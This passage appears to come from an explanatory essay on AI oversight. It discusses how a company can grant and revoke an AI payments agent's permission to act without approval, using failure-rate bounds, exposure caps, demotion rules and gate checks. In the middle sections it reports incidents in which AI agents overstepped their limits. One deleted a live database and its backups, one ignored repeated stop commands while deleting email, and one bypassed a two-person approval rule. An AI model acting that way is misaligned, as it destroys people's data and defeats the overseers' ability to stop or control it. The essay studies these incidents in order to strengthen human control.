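The director can grant permission for a limited time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out a method for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which past safe operation justifies only a limited further period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how the evidence from each safe period then supports a stronger prediction about the next.

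Suppose people eventually notice every mistake the payments agent makes, after exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 30 days. As before, the director starts out 75% confident that the agent gets no more than 1 payment in 10,000 wrong. She wants at least a 90% chance that every payment in the permitted period will be correct, for any failure rates consistent with that starting belief.

On day 36, she can justify about 300 more payments, or 15 days. If the record is still clean on day 51, it counts as about 530 payments, which justifies another 21 days. On day 72, the next period is 27 days. The periods can't grow beyond about 53 days, or 1,050 payments, because even an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments has a 10% chance of at least one failure in that many.

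Each renewal has to use the weighted record. If the director counted the first 15 days as successful because no mistakes had appeared by day 51, she would be justifying each period with payments whose mistakes hadn't had time to surface. The result also depends heavily on her starting belief. Under the uniform prior, she would have only even odds of another 300 correct payments.

Koopman and Wagner propose in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that a developer could deploy a car when its expected level of safety is acceptable, even if the uncertainty around that level is still uncomfortably wide. The developer must then meet a stricter duty to monitor the cars in use and correct problems. Traditional safety engineering, by contrast, requires the first vehicle sold to be safe enough without further changes.

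Their reason is that even a huge test programme misses rare events. Suppose a developer collects 100 million miles of road data. Many kinds of event that each happen about once in that distance won't appear in the data, but if there are many such kinds, one or another of them will occur fairly often once the cars are on the road.

Waiting for crashes would be an unacceptable way to learn about these events, so Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to near misses too. If near misses are much more common than crashes, fixing their causes can improve confidence faster than losses accumulate. For the payments agent, a near miss might be a duplicate payment that the clerk cancels before its due date or a transfer that the banking software refuses, and the director would hear about either within days.

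They also warn developers not to lower their initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. That warning matters here because "deploy and learn" is an easy excuse for deploying early. Their approach sets no numerical threshold for when the director can reasonably expect safety, and it can't correct for mistakes nobody reports. It does give her a good reason to set up audits before she grants the permission, since otherwise the promised feedback may never come.

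### A cap on pending exposure

Pending exposure is the harm that could still emerge from actions already taken whose outcomes aren't yet known. A daily spending limit controls how fast this exposure grows, but not how large it becomes, which also depends on how long mistakes stay hidden. At a steady pace,

undiscovered wrong payments = payments per day × failure rate × mean failure delay

With 20 payments a day, a 1% failure rate and a mean delay of 30 days, the company has about six undiscovered wrong payments at any time. If each costs £1,000, the undiscovered losses total about £6,000.

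The director can also solve the formula for the number of payments to allow each day. Suppose the company can bear £10,000 of undiscovered losses. To be cautious, she uses the upper bound of 1% from day 36 as the failure rate. The agent may then make up to 33 payments a day without approval, so its usual 20 are acceptable. If the mean delay might be 60 days, the same record gives a bound of 1.7% and the limit falls to about 10 a day. The longer delay lowers the limit both by weakening the record and by keeping each mistake hidden for longer.

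Mistakes that nobody notices stay in the total exposure, however long the wait, until someone audits the payments. If half of all mistakes go unnoticed, an agent with a 1% failure rate adds one hidden mistake every ten days, or about 36 a year.

A limit of this kind controls expected losses, but a fraud or a shared fault could make a whole run of payments wrong. The company also needs a cap that doesn't depend on any failure rate. It might allow at most £500,000 of unapproved payments less than 90 days old. If payments average £1,000, the agent would reach the cap after 500 payments, in 25 days. The clerk would then have to approve further payments until the oldest ones passed 90 days. Spread evenly over 90 days, the 500 payments come to five or six a day.

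Clinical trials have similar rules for pausing. Van Werkhoven and colleagues mention two. One, by Polley and colleagues, suspends recruitment according to how much follow-up patients have completed. The other, by Bekele and colleagues, suspends it when the predicted risk to future patients is too high.

### When a late failure arrives

Suppose the director drops the approval requirement on day 36, and a wrong payment from day 20 is discovered on day 40. The record now counts as about 358 payments with one failure, which puts the bound at 1.3%. The agent no longer qualifies, so the clerk goes back to approving every payment. If no other mistake is found, the agent will qualify again on day 48.

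If the same mistake comes to light on day 50, the record counts as about 513 payments and the bound is 0.92%. The agent keeps its permission, although the director wouldn't have granted it on day 36 if she had known about the mistake. She should judge this permission on the current evidence, because it makes little sense to withdraw a permission that she would be justified in granting again the next day.

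She should still reopen any other promotion that relied on the clean record. If on day 45 she allowed the agent to pay foreign suppliers, partly because its domestic payments had no known mistakes, one of the payments she relied on was wrong. She also has to reconsider promotions that the same cause could affect, such as those in other departments that use the misread invoice format.

The length of the delay can matter more than the mistake. If a duplicate payment surfaces after 80 days in a company that expected to find duplicates within 45, the director has been giving recent payments too much weight in every record that uses the 45-day estimate. She has to recalculate all of those records, including the ones with no failures.

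A simpler rule would reset the count to zero after a late failure, as Taneja and Weber do after a rejected proposal. An agent reset on day 50 would requalify on day 86. This is harsh on an agent whose current bound is still within the limit, but it is the right rule if somebody rewrites the agent's instructions in response to the mistake.

Whichever rule she uses, the director should restore approval as soon as a serious mistake surfaces and do the calculation afterwards, because the same cause may have produced other mistakes that are still hidden. Approval takes the clerk 20 minutes a day, at one minute per payment.

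Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this kind of clustering. In simplified form, the rate of incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + sum of φ(t − s) over past incidents at times s

where μ is the baseline rate and φ is the extra risk that each past incident adds, which fades with time. A supervisor chooses how carefully to check the work and how readily to switch between running it herself with AI assistance and leaving it to the agent. She has to weigh the cost of supervision and of each handover against the damage from incidents.

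Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones, using records of 163 sessions with coding agents and 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing goals. In both sets, a model that included the history of incidents predicted new data better than one that didn't. They call the result exploratory, and the held-out coding sessions contained only 52 incidents. In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch control between the person and the agent did better than leaving either in charge throughout.

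The model assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with slower detection, incidents could accumulate before she reacts, which may make sustained supervision more valuable. The best policy would then depend on whether the extra risk outlasts the delay. Taking back control 39 days later is too late to prevent further mistakes if the first one raised the risk for only an afternoon, but it still prevents losses if the agent has stored the wrong bank details for a supplier. So the model is a good argument for reacting quickly to mistakes that surface quickly, but the director can't yet use it to decide how to supervise for mistakes that surface late.

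A demotion must also apply to work already under way. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) treats an agent's authority as a state that can shrink or recover as the evidence for it changes, up to a ceiling the organisation sets. The software numbers each version of this authority. If it approves a trade under version 41 and the agent's limit falls before the trade goes out, the authority moves to version 42 and the software rejects the old approval.

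The payments agent needs the same protection, because it may schedule a transfer weeks before the due date. If the director demotes the agent before then, the scheduled transfer should go back to the clerk. Shajari's design also records which evidence supports each permission, so that a change in the evidence triggers a review only of the permissions that depend on it. The director would then know which promotions to reopen. Shajari, an independent researcher, has tested the design only with simulated trading.

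### Actions that should never qualify on a record

Taneja and Weber sort actions into 33 classes, 13 of which always require approval, however long the clean record. These include reading credentials, releasing software to users, changing who has access to a system and deleting a repository. They argue that a clean record does not make an unrecoverable action recoverable.

This is true but incomplete as an argument, because companies also let people take actions that nobody can undo. The argument needs to include the size of the loss. Suppose the director accepts a 1% failure rate when a mistake costs £1,000, an average loss of £10 per payment. For a £500,000 transfer that nobody could recover, the same average loss means a failure rate below 1 in 50,000. Showing that would take 150,000 clean payments of the same kind, or more than 20 years at 20 a day, so "never" is a fair description.

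People sometimes have little time to react when an AI system fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those involved agents working with high autonomy. One coding agent used an access token issued for managing web domains to delete a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

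In 42 incidents, a person tried to intervene and failed. One user watched an agent delete her email while it ignored her repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Another category, also with 42 incidents, covers cases where the people affected had no effective way to repair the damage. The categories overlap, so their counts can't be added to get a total.

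According to the study, these are counts of reported cases and don't show how common such failures are. The 54 out of 60 is also partly a matter of definition, because a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. The individual cases are better evidence, and they show that a stop button may not help when an action finishes in seconds, so it is important to decide beforehand what the agent can do.

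Keeping the approval requirement isn't always enough. In one incident, an agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to a live system, and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Where possible, a company should make an action reversible before giving an agent any means of taking it. According to the study, people can undo an action only if it leaves intact whatever they need to undo it.

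For supplier payments, that means scheduling transfers for their due dates and holding the first payment to any new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier. Actions that can't be designed this way, such as closing the company's main bank account, should stay with people.

### Gates and scores

A more basic objection is that we shouldn't use a number to decide what an agent may do. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules that determines whether the agent may go ahead before each important action. Every mandatory check, or gate, must pass, and good results elsewhere can't make up for one that doesn't. If a gate fails or its result is unknown, the agent must try again, hand over to a person or stop.

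Combining measures into a single score is risky because good results on some can offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example, which blocks a message when a weighted sum of three risk estimates reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two risks are absent, so it gets through. Similarly, a payments agent with an excellent record could send money to an unknown account if its record and the account check were combined into one score.

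Zabolotnii compared gates with a weighted score on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. With example values for the weights and threshold, the score allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 it should have sent to a person. But once tuned in hindsight, the score matched the gates in every case. Zabolotnii shows that, when each warning is either on or off, the two methods agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to block the action.

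The objection is right about scores that let a strength hide a weakness, and the director should keep the list of approved accounts separate from the record. But gates can't replace the record. If she made "all earlier payments were correct" a mandatory gate, its result would stay unknown while the agent kept working, because some payments would always be pending. Under the contract's rules, the agent could then never make a payment alone. To decide whether it may make any payments without approval, she needs a limit on how much uncertainty she will accept, such as an upper bound of 1%. She can then use gates to decide whether each payment goes out.

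The contract also treats human review as unavailable if no qualified person can respond in time, and the action must then wait or stop. This rule is useful for the payments agent. When the clerk is on holiday, payments above the limit should queue for her return, or for a colleague with the same authority, rather than go out by default.

Zabolotnii's studies use only constructed cases. In one study, a model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the gates. The gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions in these cases because neither had a check for those faults. A missed discount would likewise pass the payments agent's gates, and the payment would enter the agent's record as clean.
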